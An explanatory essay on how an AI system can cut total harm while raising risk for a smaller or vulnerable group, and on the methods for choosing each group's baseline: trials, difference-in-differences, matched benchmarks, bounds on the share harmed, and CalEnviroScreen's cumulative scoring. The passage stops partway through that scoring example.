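# Detecting harm shifted onto vulnerable groups when AI lowers total risk

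## How total harm can fall while one group's risk rises

Hospitals, carmakers and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for decisions that affect people's safety, such as which patient a doctor sees first, when a car brakes and which payment a bank blocks. One way to judge such a system is to compare the total harm that occurs with it to the total that would have occurred without it. That total can fall even when one group's risk rises, because a system can prevent hundreds of injuries in one part of the population while causing dozens in another. Specialists in regulation and medicine wrote about this problem decades ago, mostly without considering AI. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare harm with and without the system separately for each group that might be worse off.

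### The arithmetic of a total

In an invented example, an AI system replaces an older way of protecting 100,000 people from some injury. Group A has 90,000 members and group B has 10,000.

| | People | Harms per 1,000, before | Harms per 1,000, after | Harms before | Harms after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90,000 | 10 | 6 | 900 | 540 | −360 |
| Group B | 10,000 | 20 | 26 | 200 | 260 | +60 |
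| Everyone | 100,000 | 11 | 8 | 1,100 | 800 | −300 |

Total harm drops by 27 percent. Harm in group B goes up by 30 percent. Both figures are correct, and they fit together because the change in total harm is a sum over groups, in which each group contributes its size multiplied by its change in risk:

change in total harm = Σ (group size × change in group risk)

Here that gives 90,000 × (−0.004) + 10,000 × (+0.006) = −360 + 60 = −300.

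Group A is nine times as large as group B, so a one-point fall in A's risk cancels a nine-point rise in B's. With A's risk down by 4 per 1,000, B's could rise by anything less than 36 per 1,000, from 20 to almost 56, and total harm would still fall. The smaller the group, the more its risk can rise before total harm does. For a group that makes up 1 percent of a population, a one-point fall in everyone else's risk cancels a 99-point rise in the group's.

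Increases and decreases in risk can also offset each other within a group. Group A's risk fell by an average of 4 per 1,000, but the risk to a few thousand of its members could have risen. In group B, 260 people are harmed with the system instead of the expected 200, and nobody can tell which of them would otherwise have been safe. The increase shows up only when the harm rate with the system is compared with the rate without it, and nobody can observe the rate without it directly once the system is running.

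### Risk, baseline and vulnerability

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). In the invented example every harm is equally severe, so risk is the expected number of harms per 1,000 people. Aggregate risk is the expected harm summed or averaged over everyone counted. In the example it falls from 1,100 harms to 800, or from 11 to 8 per 1,000. Harm to anyone outside the count is not included in these figures.

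A group's baseline is the risk it would face without the AI system, or with the system that the AI replaces. Group B's baseline is 20 per 1,000, not zero or group A's rate. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, makes the same point about workers who clean up toxic waste sites. A cleanup program adds to their risk only to the extent that the work is more dangerous than the job they would otherwise have held.

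A vulnerable group consists of people who are more exposed to a harm, more easily injured by it, or less able to recover from it. For automated cars, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) suggests a long list of such groups, including road workers, children, cyclists, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. Clothing can raise exposure if the software that recognizes people has learned from too few examples of people wearing it. Koopman and Widen describe a construction worker in yellow whom a car might not recognize as a person because few people in its training data wore yellow. So a group may be especially vulnerable to automated cars even if it was not especially vulnerable to human drivers.

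### Harm shifts, unequal gains and old disparities

A harm shift occurs when one group's risk rises above its own baseline while aggregate risk falls, as happens to group B. Two other situations also leave B worse off than A and are easy to confuse with a harm shift. In one, an unequal gain, every group's risk falls, but some groups gain less than others. In the other, a disparity that existed before the AI system persists. The table below keeps group A's fall from 10 to 6 and varies only the outcome for group B, whose risk starts at twice A's.

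| Group B's risk per 1,000 | Total harms after | B's risk as a multiple of A's, after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 26 | 800 | 4.3 | Harm shift |
| 20 → 20 | 740 | 3.3 | B neither gains nor loses |
| 20 → 19 | 730 | 3.2 | Unequal gain |
| 20 → 12 | 660 | 2.0 | Both gain; the old disparity persists |

The ratio between the groups' risks grows in each of the first three rows, but only the first row contains a harm shift, so a widening gap is weak evidence of one. Comparing the groups only after the system arrives gives even weaker evidence. In the last row, B's risk is double A's, which looks like a fault in the system, although B's members have gained more per person than A's. Such a comparison can also miss a harm shift. If a small group's rate rises from 5 to 6 harms per 1,000 while a large group's falls from 10 to 6, the two groups end up equal even though the small one has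 suffered a harm shift.

Disparities that predate an AI system are common enough to affect evaluations in practice. Wiener cites the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State and found that injuries caused by treatment were more frequent among older patients, among the uninsured, and in hospitals in poor minority neighborhoods. If an AI system were installed in those hospitals, these disparities would already be present, and an evaluator who only compared one group with another would attribute them to the system.

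According to Koopman and Widen, the European Commission's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm to road users falls. It also recommends, separately, that automated vehicles should adapt their behavior to redress existing inequalities in risk. A carmaker could satisfy the first recommendation without doing anything about the second.

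### Where the new risk lands

The standard vocabulary for side effects of this kind comes from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They call the danger that a measure aims to reduce the target risk, and any danger that the measure creates a countervailing risk. They then ask whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk, and whether it falls on the same people. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, reproduce the resulting grid:

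| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Surgery on the carotid artery, in the neck, is a risk offset because it prevents many strokes but causes some in the same group of patients. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) describes a risk substitution in England. After the mad cow disease scandal, regulators replaced reusable instruments for removing tonsils with single-use ones to avoid spreading the human form of the disease. Several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death followed, and the regulators reversed the decision in less than a year. Risk transfer occurs when strict rules in one country push a polluting industry into another. A police chase can produce a risk transformation, since it protects the suspect's possible future victims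 from crime but exposes bystanders to speeding cars. Wiener cites a newspaper count of 8,074 chases in California in 1994, which killed 39 people, including 12 bystanders.

Harm shifts belong in the bottom row of the grid, the only row that involves different people. The invented example is a risk transfer because both groups face the same injury. A risk transfer is not always a harm shift, because total risk may not fall. Lofstedt and Schlag point out that exported pollution can increase overall risk where the receiving country regulates badly.

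Passenger-side airbags are perhaps the clearest real case from before the age of AI. According to Wiener's figures, they saved 332 people in the United States between 1986 and late 1997 and killed 52 who would otherwise have lived, a net saving of 280 lives. But 49 of the 52 were children, and one analysis found that installing a passenger airbag raised the risk of death for a child in the front seat by 21 to 88 percent. The case also shows that whether a shift appears in the grid depends on how finely an analyst divides the population. If all front-seat passengers are treated as one population, airbags produced a risk offset, but if children and adults are separated, the same deaths become a risk transfer.

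Reducing total harm can raise one group's risk, but how often this happens is much less certain. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple observed that safety rules sometimes only move risk from some people to others, and admitted that nobody knew how common such cases were. Wiener says he lists examples to show how widespread the problem may be, without vouching for each one. Critics have called some of the standard examples hypothetical or badly documented, a charge that Graham and Wiener rejected in a published reply. Rascoff and Revesz raise a different objection, which seems to me harder to dismiss.

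Some critics argue that analysts of risk tradeoffs look for harmful side effects and ignore beneficial ones. For instance, stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust cleaned the air and also reduced deaths from accidental carbon monoxide poisoning and from suicide by the same means. An evaluator who suspects a harm shift therefore has to count the affected group's indirect gains as well as its losses.

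Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, draws attention to risks that fall on a "forgotten group" outside the regulator's jurisdiction, with no voice in the decision. This is one reason the people whose risk rises go uncounted. A company that evaluates an AI system only on its own customers is in much the same position as that regulator.

### Four ways an AI system can cause a shift

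Many AI systems produce a score and trigger an action when it passes a chosen threshold. Suppose a hospital program scores patients for a disease and refers everyone above the threshold for an invasive test. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cases but more needless tests on healthy people. If the disease is common among older patients and rare among younger ones, older patients receive most of the early diagnoses, while younger patients receive mostly needless tests and their complications. Airbags pose the same problem. A weaker airbag kills fewer children but saves fewer adults, so changing only the force reduces deaths in one group and increases them in the other. Wiener contrasts this with a "smart" airbag that senses the speed of the collision or the size of the occupant and adjusts itself, which could reduce both kinds of death. Likewise, a more accurate model can reduce both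 missed cases and false alarms, which moving an existing model's threshold cannot do.

A second cause is the reallocation of attention. Wiener describes the problem of triage in hospitals, where caring for one patient takes away care that others might have had. An AI system that ranks cases changes who waits. If it detects urgent cases well in one group and poorly in another, staff reach the first group sooner and the second group's urgent cases wait longer, even though staff treat each patient as they did before.

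AI systems can also use up attention themselves. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of driverless taxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents injured a person, and the Tenderloin has unusually many emergency calls anyway, so the cluster does not establish that harm shifted onto people there. But a count of driverless taxi crashes would leave out any harm caused by delaying a fire engine or an ambulance.

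People also change how they behave around a system. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human-driven cars, with the driver behind always legally to blame. Drivers following a robotaxi expect it to brake as a person would, and some hit it when it stops for no reason they can see. If the company counts only crashes that were its own car's fault, its record omits the added danger to people in the following cars. Koopman and Widen conclude that safety figures must include all crashes, regardless of fault. Robotaxis may also attract passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars, and the lost fares could weaken public transport for the people who still depend on it.

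Finally, some harms are caused by people who can change their targets in response to a new safeguard. If a bank installs an AI fraud detector in its mobile app, some criminals may give up, and total losses may fall. Others may turn to customers who bank by telephone, many of them elderly, who then lose more than before. This is called displacement, where harm prevented in one place, service or population reappears in another. If the bank looked only at its figures for the app, it would see the fall in losses there but not the rise among telephone customers.

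An evaluator can often see the effects of a moved threshold in the system's own records. The effects of diverted attention, changed behavior and displaced attacks mostly appear in other data, such as ambulance response times or the losses of people who never used the system.

### Koopman and Widen's case against the net figure

The most direct argument against relying on totals comes from the debate over automated driving. Many in that industry hold that a computer driver is acceptable if it is no more dangerous overall than a human driver, a condition known as positive risk balance. A German government ethics commission gave the idea much of its influence in 2017. Koopman and Widen call the condition "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a vehicle must not increase total harm but must also pass other tests.

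Their central thought experiment supposes that automated vehicles cut road deaths by half, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They concede that such a specific outcome is unlikely. It would still be an extreme harm shift, because these children's risk would have risen unless they already made up at least half of all road deaths. In a companion example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, and every remaining death occurs because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, so there is no harm shift among them. The objection is that the manufacturer's cars kill people by breaking a traffic rule. Both examples support the same conclusion about net figures, but only the school-bus case concerns how risk is distributed.

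Koopman and Widen also quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who considers an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thinks it may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives on balance. In their other paper, Koopman and Widen imagine total deaths falling by half while pedestrian deaths double. In a hypothetical case with 100 road deaths at the start, 20 of them pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise to 40, from a fifth of the total to four fifths, while all other deaths would fall from 80 to 10.

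Thought experiments of this sort can show that a total omits something people care about, but not how much they care about it. Koopman and Widen mostly phrase their claim as a prediction that the public and safety advocates are unlikely to accept such transfers, particularly onto vulnerable groups, and they offer little direct evidence for it. They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, including a limit on total risk and a separate limit on risk transfer. Calculating these risks does not settle whether a large enough benefit could ever justify breaching the limit on risk transfer, which is a moral question.

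Someone who cares only about total harm still has a reason to look for harm shifts. Wiener would choose the measure that reduces target risk the most after subtracting any increase in countervailing risk. He rejects a strict "do no harm" rule because it would forbid measures with large benefits and small side effects. But he adds that a countervailing risk matters even when the benefits exceed it, because another design might avoid it. In the invented example, the net reduction is 360 − 60 = 300 harms. A revised system that preserved group A's gain and returned group B to its baseline would prevent 360. An evaluator who knew only that total harm had fallen from 1,100 to 800 would have no reason to look for the 60 harms added to group B.

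## Choosing the baseline for each group

In the invented example, staff can count the 260 harms that group B suffers with the AI system, but not the 200 it would have suffered without it. An evaluator has to estimate that baseline using data from other people or other periods, and a poor estimate can falsely suggest a harm shift or hide a real one.

The estimate also has to be specific to B. Before the system, the average risk across the whole population was 11 per 1,000. Comparing B's 26 per 1,000 with that average would suggest 150 added harms instead of 60, and would make B seem worse off even if its risk had fallen from 20 to 15. Conversely, the risk for a group that starts out safe could rise from 5 to 9 per 1,000 and still look like an improvement on 11.

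Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its turnpike. People who mostly travel on those roads therefore need a different baseline from people who mostly use the turnpike.

### Current practice, the best alternative or the last version

The usual baseline is current practice, meaning whatever protects the group today, and a harm shift is defined against it. An evaluator might instead compare the system with the best available alternative. Suppose an AI system cut B's risk from 20 to 18 per 1,000, but another product already on sale would have cut it to 14. B's members are safer than before, so no harm shift has occurred, but they still suffer 40 harms that the buyer could have avoided by choosing the other product. This comparison is easy to misuse, because the best product for group A may not be the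 best for group B. If an evaluator takes each group's lowest figure from a different product, no product on sale can match the resulting baseline.

Developers usually compare a software update with the version before it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what happens when a regulator approves a long series of such updates. In its framework, an update passes if at least one measure of performance improves and none worsens by more than a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the test treats as acceptable. Suppose the measures are the risks of groups A and B, and the margin for B is 1 per 1,000. If each update slightly lowered A's risk, six updates could raise B's from 20 to 26 per 1,000, even if all six test results were correct. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

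Comparing every update with the first approved version would stop B's risk at 21, but it would also let B lose earlier gains. If B's risk had fallen to 12, an update that returned it to 20 would pass. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules, while stricter rules that limited the rate of bad approvals controlled it and still let most good updates through. The simulations assumed an unchanging population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such safeguards lose their guarantee when the data change over time, as medical data tend to.

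Besides making the comparison with the latest version, an evaluator checking for a harm shift needs to know what B's risk would be today under the practice that the first version replaced. A figure from several years ago may no longer be accurate.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment gives the most trustworthy estimate. Suppose evaluators in the invented example split each group in half by lot, and give the AI system to one half only. They should expect roughly these results:

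| | People in each half | Harms, old practice | Harms, AI system | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45,000 | 450 | 270 | −4 |
| Group B | 5,000 | 100 | 130 | +6 |

The half of group B that keeps the old practice serves as B's baseline. Because assignment to the system is random, the two halves of B do not differ systematically in age, health or any other trait, including traits nobody recorded.

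Evaluators should name the groups and the outcome before they see the data. If they instead test 20 groups afterwards, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent harm shift where none exists, assuming the tests are independent. Even when the groups are named in advance, the trial needs enough members of B to tell 100 harms from 130.

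A trial can still give the wrong baseline if one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. For example, an AI system that ranks patients in a shared queue may move group A's patients forward. Group B's patients then wait longer, including those assigned to the old practice. If risk in group B rises from 20 to 24 per 1,000 under the old practice and to 26 under the AI, the trial shows an increase of 2 when the true increase is 6. Randomly assigning whole hospitals avoids the problem, as long as few patients move between them.

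The people who enrol in a trial may also differ from the people the system will affect. Frail patients and those who do not speak the local language are often missing from trials, and they may be the ones at risk. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, notes that statisticians can correct for this by reweighting the sample if recorded characteristics explain who took part. Reweighting will not correct the estimate if participation depends on characteristics that were not recorded.

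### Staggered rollout and difference-in-differences

Many organisations never run a trial but do introduce a system at some sites before others. The sites still waiting can then serve as a comparison. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the waiting sites from the change at the sites that adopted the system:

effect on a group = (change in its risk at adopting sites) − (change in its risk at waiting sites)

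Suppose the invented system reaches some hospitals a year before the rest.

| Harms per 1,000 | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, adopting hospitals | 18 | 26 | +8 |
| Group B, waiting hospitals | 17 | 19 | +2 |
| Group A, adopting hospitals | 11 | 6 | −5 |
| Group A, waiting hospitals | 12 | 11 | −1 |

Each group needs its own baseline because B's risk was already rising while A's was falling. In the adopting hospitals, B's risk was 18 last year and was rising by 2 anyway, so its baseline is 20. Its risk actually rose by 8, so the estimated effect of the system on B is 8 − 2 = +6. An evaluator who simply compared before and after would attribute all 8 to the system. For group A, the estimated effect is −5 − (−1) = −4. Using the average change at the waiting hospitals, a fall of 0.7, for both groups would put the effect on B at 8.7.

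This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the system, group B's risk would have changed by the same amount at the adopting hospitals as it did at the waiting ones. The two sets of hospitals can start at different levels of risk. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but similar trends over several earlier years make it more believable. It fails if managers send the system first to hospitals where B's risk is already rising, or if a clinic that serves mostly group B closes near the adopting hospitals in the same year.

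Movement between hospitals can also hide harm shifted onto B. If B's sickest members leave the adopting hospitals, B's rate there falls although nobody has become safer. If they go to the waiting hospitals, they also raise the rate that the evaluator subtracts, which hides more of the shift.

Staggered adoption can bias the estimate when an effect grows over time. Suppose the harm to group B is +6 in a hospital's first year with the system and +9 in its second. An evaluator might compare late adopters in their first year with early adopters in their second. The late hospitals' risk has risen by 6 and the early hospitals' by another 3, so the estimate is +3, half the true first-year effect. Some standard regression methods include such comparisons without any warning to the user. Comparing adopters only with sites that do not yet have the system avoids this problem, but it leaves no comparison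 for the last sites to adopt. Randomizing the order of adoption also helps, because it makes parallel trends more plausible.

### Matched historical benchmarks

Sometimes there is no comparable group without the system at the same time, so the evaluator has to build a baseline from existing records. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at the driverless-car company Waymo, did this with police-reported crashes of human drivers, separated by place, road type, severity and type of crash. The estimate is sound only if, after such matching, the system is the only remaining difference that affects risk.

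Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical example of a badly chosen baseline, in which an evaluator compares a new automated car, driven in fair weather on empty city streets, with an average human driver. The average driver has a 12-year-old car, uses dangerous secondary roads, drives in snow and is sometimes drunk. Koopman and Widen would match the driving environment, the vehicle and the driver, as well as the victims' age and whether they were walking, cycling or in a car. Matching on victims matters most for detecting a harm shift, because a benchmark without it has no baseline for pedestrians.

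Including drunk drivers in the benchmark is partly a policy decision. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving, so a car that only matches the average is more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. A regulator may reasonably require cars to match the sober, attentive driver. But drunk drivers are part of the risk pedestrians face today, and leaving these drivers out would lower the pedestrians' baseline and could make an improvement look like a harm shift.

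Records also differ in completeness. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites an estimate that 15 percent of injury crashes in the United States never reach the police, and that the police fail to log another 9 percent. A company that detects every crash of its own cars will therefore look worse than it should when compared with police records. Uneven recording between groups is even more dangerous. Suppose B's true risk stays at 20 per 1,000, but staff used to record only three quarters of its harms and the new system records them all. B's rate then appears to rise from 15 to 20. If recording instead drops from complete to three quarters, a true rise from 20 to 26 looks like a slight fall, to 19.5.

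### Risk subsidies

A baseline can match the people and the conditions and still hide harm if the AI system is introduced alongside another safety improvement. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. In their hypothetical, automated vehicles have a death rate 10 percent lower than the existing fleet's, under comparable conditions and with comparable drivers. But every automated vehicle has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the braking accounts for the entire improvement. The same car is more dangerous with the computer driving than it would be with a person driving.

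Some invented figures for one group, pedestrians, show how this works:

| | Pedestrians harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Older cars without automatic braking, human driver | 20 |
| New cars with automatic braking, human driver | 12 |
| New cars with automatic braking, computer driver | 18 |

Pedestrian risk is 10 percent lower than with the older cars, but 50 percent higher than with the same new cars driven by humans. If people could buy the braking without the computer driver, 12 is the right baseline for judging the automation. If the two came only as a package and buyers would otherwise keep their old cars, pedestrians would have faced a risk of 20 without the new cars, so that is the baseline to use. An evaluator who can switch the features on and off separately should report both figures. The braking may also offset harm from the computer driver for only one group. Passengers might gain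 from both features, while pedestrians gain from the braking and lose from the computer driver.

Koopman and Widen cite Goodall's 2023 analysis of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, as evidence that risk subsidies occur, but they misdescribe its result. They say it found an 11 percent higher crash rate with Autopilot on than with it off. The 11 percent is how much reported crash rates rose when Goodall adjusted them for the ages of Tesla owners, who include few of the youngest drivers, and it doesn't measure the effect of turning Autopilot on.

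Goodall's comparison of Autopilot with manual driving is in a different part of the article. He used Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, which at the time listed separate crash rates for cars on Autopilot and for cars under manual control with active safety features such as emergency braking. Both sets of cars had the braking, so it could not flatter the automation. Autopilot's crash rate was 43 percent lower on average. But drivers did 93 percent of their Autopilot miles on freeways, compared with 30 percent of their manual miles, and in a large study of American drivers the crash rate off freeways was 2.01 times the rate on them. Goodall recalculated both rates as if 28 percent of the miles had been on freeways, the share in that study. For Autopilot in the first quarter of 2021, the sum is:

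23.9 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles

The manual rate rose only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Across all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two quarters Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual rate.

The analysis neither demonstrates nor rules out a risk subsidy. The figures for road use came from a study of only 28 cars, much of it around Boston. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so the riskier moments are driven manually, which could account for some of Autopilot's remaining advantage. Tesla also counted a crash only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. A car can hit a pedestrian without setting off its airbags, so these reports are nearly useless for measuring harm to people outside the car.

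Tesla later removed the comparison that made the analysis possible. In January 2023 it replaced its old categories with two, driving with Autopilot and driving without it, as Goodall (2024) describes in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. In Tesla's original report for the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's unadjusted crash rate was 51 percent below that of manual driving with active safety features. In the revised report, it is 79 percent below that of all manual driving. The new manual rate is close to the old rate for cars without active safety features, even though earlier research found that drivers leave these features on in most cars, and Tesla's emergency braking turns back on every time the car starts. In eight of eleven quarters, the merged rate is higher than both of the rates it supposedly combines, which is impossible for an average. Goodall could not establish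 the reason. Without the old categories, nobody outside Tesla can use these reports to separate the effect of Autopilot from that of emergency braking.

### How many people the change harmed

Even a perfect baseline gives only the net change in a group's rate of harm. Group B's 60 additional harms could mean that 60 people were harmed who would otherwise have been safe, or that 260 were harmed while 200 others were spared. Kallus calls the share of people made worse off by a change the "fraction negatively affected." A trial can set limits on this fraction but can't measure it, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system.

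Let *r*₀ be a group's risk without the system and *r*₁ its risk with it. Everyone belongs to one of four types: safe either way, harmed either way, rescued by the system, or newly harmed by it. Write *k* for the share harmed either way, *b* for the share rescued and *h* for the share newly harmed. Those who suffer harm without the system are the first two of these, and those who suffer harm with it are the first and the last:

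*r*₀ = *k* + *b*
*r*₁ = *k* + *h*

The data give *r*₀ and *r*₁ but not *k*. Since *h* = *r*₁ − *k*, the newly harmed share is smallest when as many people as possible are harmed either way. But *k* cannot exceed *r*₀ or *r*₁, so *h* is at least *r*₁ − *r*₀, or zero if the risk fell. At the other extreme, the newly harmed are all among those harmed with the system and all among those safe without it, so *h* cannot exceed *r*₁ or 1 − *r*₀. Together:

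max(0, *r*₁ − *r*₀) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*r*₁, 1 − *r*₀)

In the invented example the pooled risk falls from 0.011 to 0.008. The lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.008, so the change newly harmed somewhere between 0 and 800 people. Working out the limits for each group separately gives a different answer:

| | Harmed either way | Rescued | Newly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, fewest newly harmed | 540 | 360 | 0 |
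| Group A, most newly harmed | 0 | 900 | 540 |
| Group B, fewest newly harmed | 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Group B, most newly harmed | 0 | 200 | 260 |

Adding the ranges for each group shows that the system newly harmed between 60 and 800 people. The minimum of 60 holds whatever happened to group A, but an evaluator who had only the pooled rates could not rule out that the system newly harmed nobody.

These limits treat the rates as exact and depend on three causal assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the system must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. People with each combination of those characteristics must have some chance of getting it and some chance of not getting it. And one person's outcome must not depend on whether someone else gets it. Random assignment ensures the first two assumptions but not the third, as with the shared queue.

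Kallus proved that averaging the limits over all recorded characteristics gives the tightest range the data allow, and applied the method to a French trial of job counselling. Switching unemployed people from a private counselling service to a public one slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower limit on the share made worse off was zero when calculated from the overall rates alone. When Kallus also used the participants' recorded characteristics, the limit was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must have kept some people from finding work in that time.

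Liang and Wu (2025) show in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* that dividing the population more finely never loosens the true limits on the number harmed. In a sample, however, a finer division can mislead. Among many small groups that the system does not affect, some will show a rise by chance and others a fall. The formula adds up the rises and counts the falls as zero, which pushes up the estimated minimum number harmed. Liang and Wu therefore fix the division using separate data and avoid making it too fine.

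Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about whether the system endangers the same people who were in danger before. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, express this as the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without the system. They argue that it is usually positive in medicine, since poor health raises a patient's risk under either treatment. For rare harms, ruling out a negative correlation barely narrows the range. In the invented example, it lowers the maximum from 800 to about 789. If the correlation were exactly 0.5 in both groups, their formula would give about 332 people newly harmed, 143 in group B and 189 in group A, even though group A's average risk fell.

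The total can also hide harm in the way a risk subsidy does. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through a side effect such as toxicity. In one of its examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the side effect harms the other half, but in each person the other effect cancels the damage, so nobody ends up worse off. Still, the half harmed by the side effect would have gained from the treatment if it had no side effect. Separating the two harms requires further assumptions about combinations of treatment and side effect that no trial can produce.

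There is also an objection to ranking treatments by the number of individuals they harm. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine patients with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth die within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. A doctor who compared each option only with the previous one would therefore end up below the original baseline. The same can happen to a regulator assessing software updates, but in the doctor's case it happens even without a margin for error.

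This circle can arise only when outcomes have more than two levels. If people are either harmed or not, the share newly harmed minus the share rescued equals the change in the group's harm rate, and rates can always be ranked from lowest to highest. Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a value and compare averages, which a randomised trial can estimate. An evaluator studying harms that range from bruises to deaths can score them by severity and compare each group's average score with that group's original baseline.

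## Identifying vulnerable groups by cumulative burden

Before estimating any baseline, an evaluator has to decide which groups need one. Many evaluations divide people by one attribute at a time. For example, a table in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection algorithm, separately compares Black, Hispanic, female and lower-income children with all the other children in the study. Making the algorithm available reduced an index of harm by about 0.27 standard deviations for Black children and 0.04 for the rest, so the gap between them narrowed. But these separate comparisons cannot show how the algorithm affected children who belonged to two or three of those categories at once.

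Suppose that group B in the invented example consists of the people who have both a low income and a chronic illness. Group A is the other 90,000 people, of whom 20,000 have only a low income, 20,000 have only a chronic illness, and 50,000 have neither. The AI system cuts the risk in each of these three subgroups from 10 to 6 per 1,000.

| Group tested | People | Harms before | Harms after | Per 1,000, before | Per 1,000, after |
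|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a low income | 30,000 | 400 | 380 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Everyone with a chronic illness | 30,000 | 400 | 380 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| People with both (group B) | 10,000 | 200 | 260 | 20 | 26 |

An evaluator who tested income and then illness would find a small improvement each time. If *p* is the share of a tested group that belongs to B, the group's risk per 1,000 changes by

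6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

When *p* is one third, the change is −0.7. The test shows a rise only when more than 40 percent of the people tested are members of B.

Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, which would leave an average of 98 people in each. At B's baseline, a group that size would suffer about two harms. Software can search the data for groups that nobody named in advance, but the same shortage of harms limits this search too.

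The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) notes that a community's disadvantage rarely comes from a single stressor. The University of Michigan's *How new tools are helping officials, communities work toward environmental justice* describes a study in which Mohai and Lee found that multiple environmental burdens were most likely to occur together in communities of color and in places where residents spoke limited English. Instead of testing burdens separately, several environmental agencies now combine them into one score for each neighborhood and rank the neighborhoods, a method called cumulative impact screening.

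### How CalEnviroScreen scores a neighborhood

The best-known screening tool is California's CalEnviroScreen, which the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) first released in 2013. It ranks about 9,100 census tracts, which typically hold 2,500 to 8,000 people each. State law reserves a quarter of the proceeds from California's carbon auctions for disadvantaged communities, which the state identifies mainly by their CalEnviroScreen scores. These communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, according to CalMatters (2026).

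*CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for the version of the tool released in July 2026. The tool groups 23 indicators into four components. The exposures component covers pollutants that people may breathe, drink or touch, and the environmental effects component covers nearby hazards such as waste sites and polluted streams. The sensitive populations component covers illness and low birth weight, and the socioeconomic factors component covers poverty, unemployment and similar disadvantages. Each census tract receives a percentile for each indicator, roughly the percentage of tracts with lower values. The tool then averages the percentiles within each component.

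August and colleagues work through a tract in Parlier, a town southeast of Fresno:

| Component | Indicators | Average percentile | Highest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 8 | 64.57 | Drinking water contaminants, 99.85 |
| Environmental effects | 6 | 40.96 | Hazardous waste, 95.28 |
| Sensitive populations | 4 | 88.54 | Low-birth-weight infants, 98.87 |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5 | 81.27 | Poverty, 97.60 |

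The first two components form the tract's pollution burden. Environmental effects get half weight because a waste site nearby shows that pollutants are present, not that anyone has come into contact with them. The other two components form its population characteristics, with equal weight:

pollution burden = (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70
population characteristics = (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91

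The tool divides each figure by the highest value of any tract in the state, multiplies by 10, and then multiplies the two results together:

56.70 ÷ 82.39 × 10 = 6.88
84.91 ÷ 96.71 × 10 = 8.78
score = 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41

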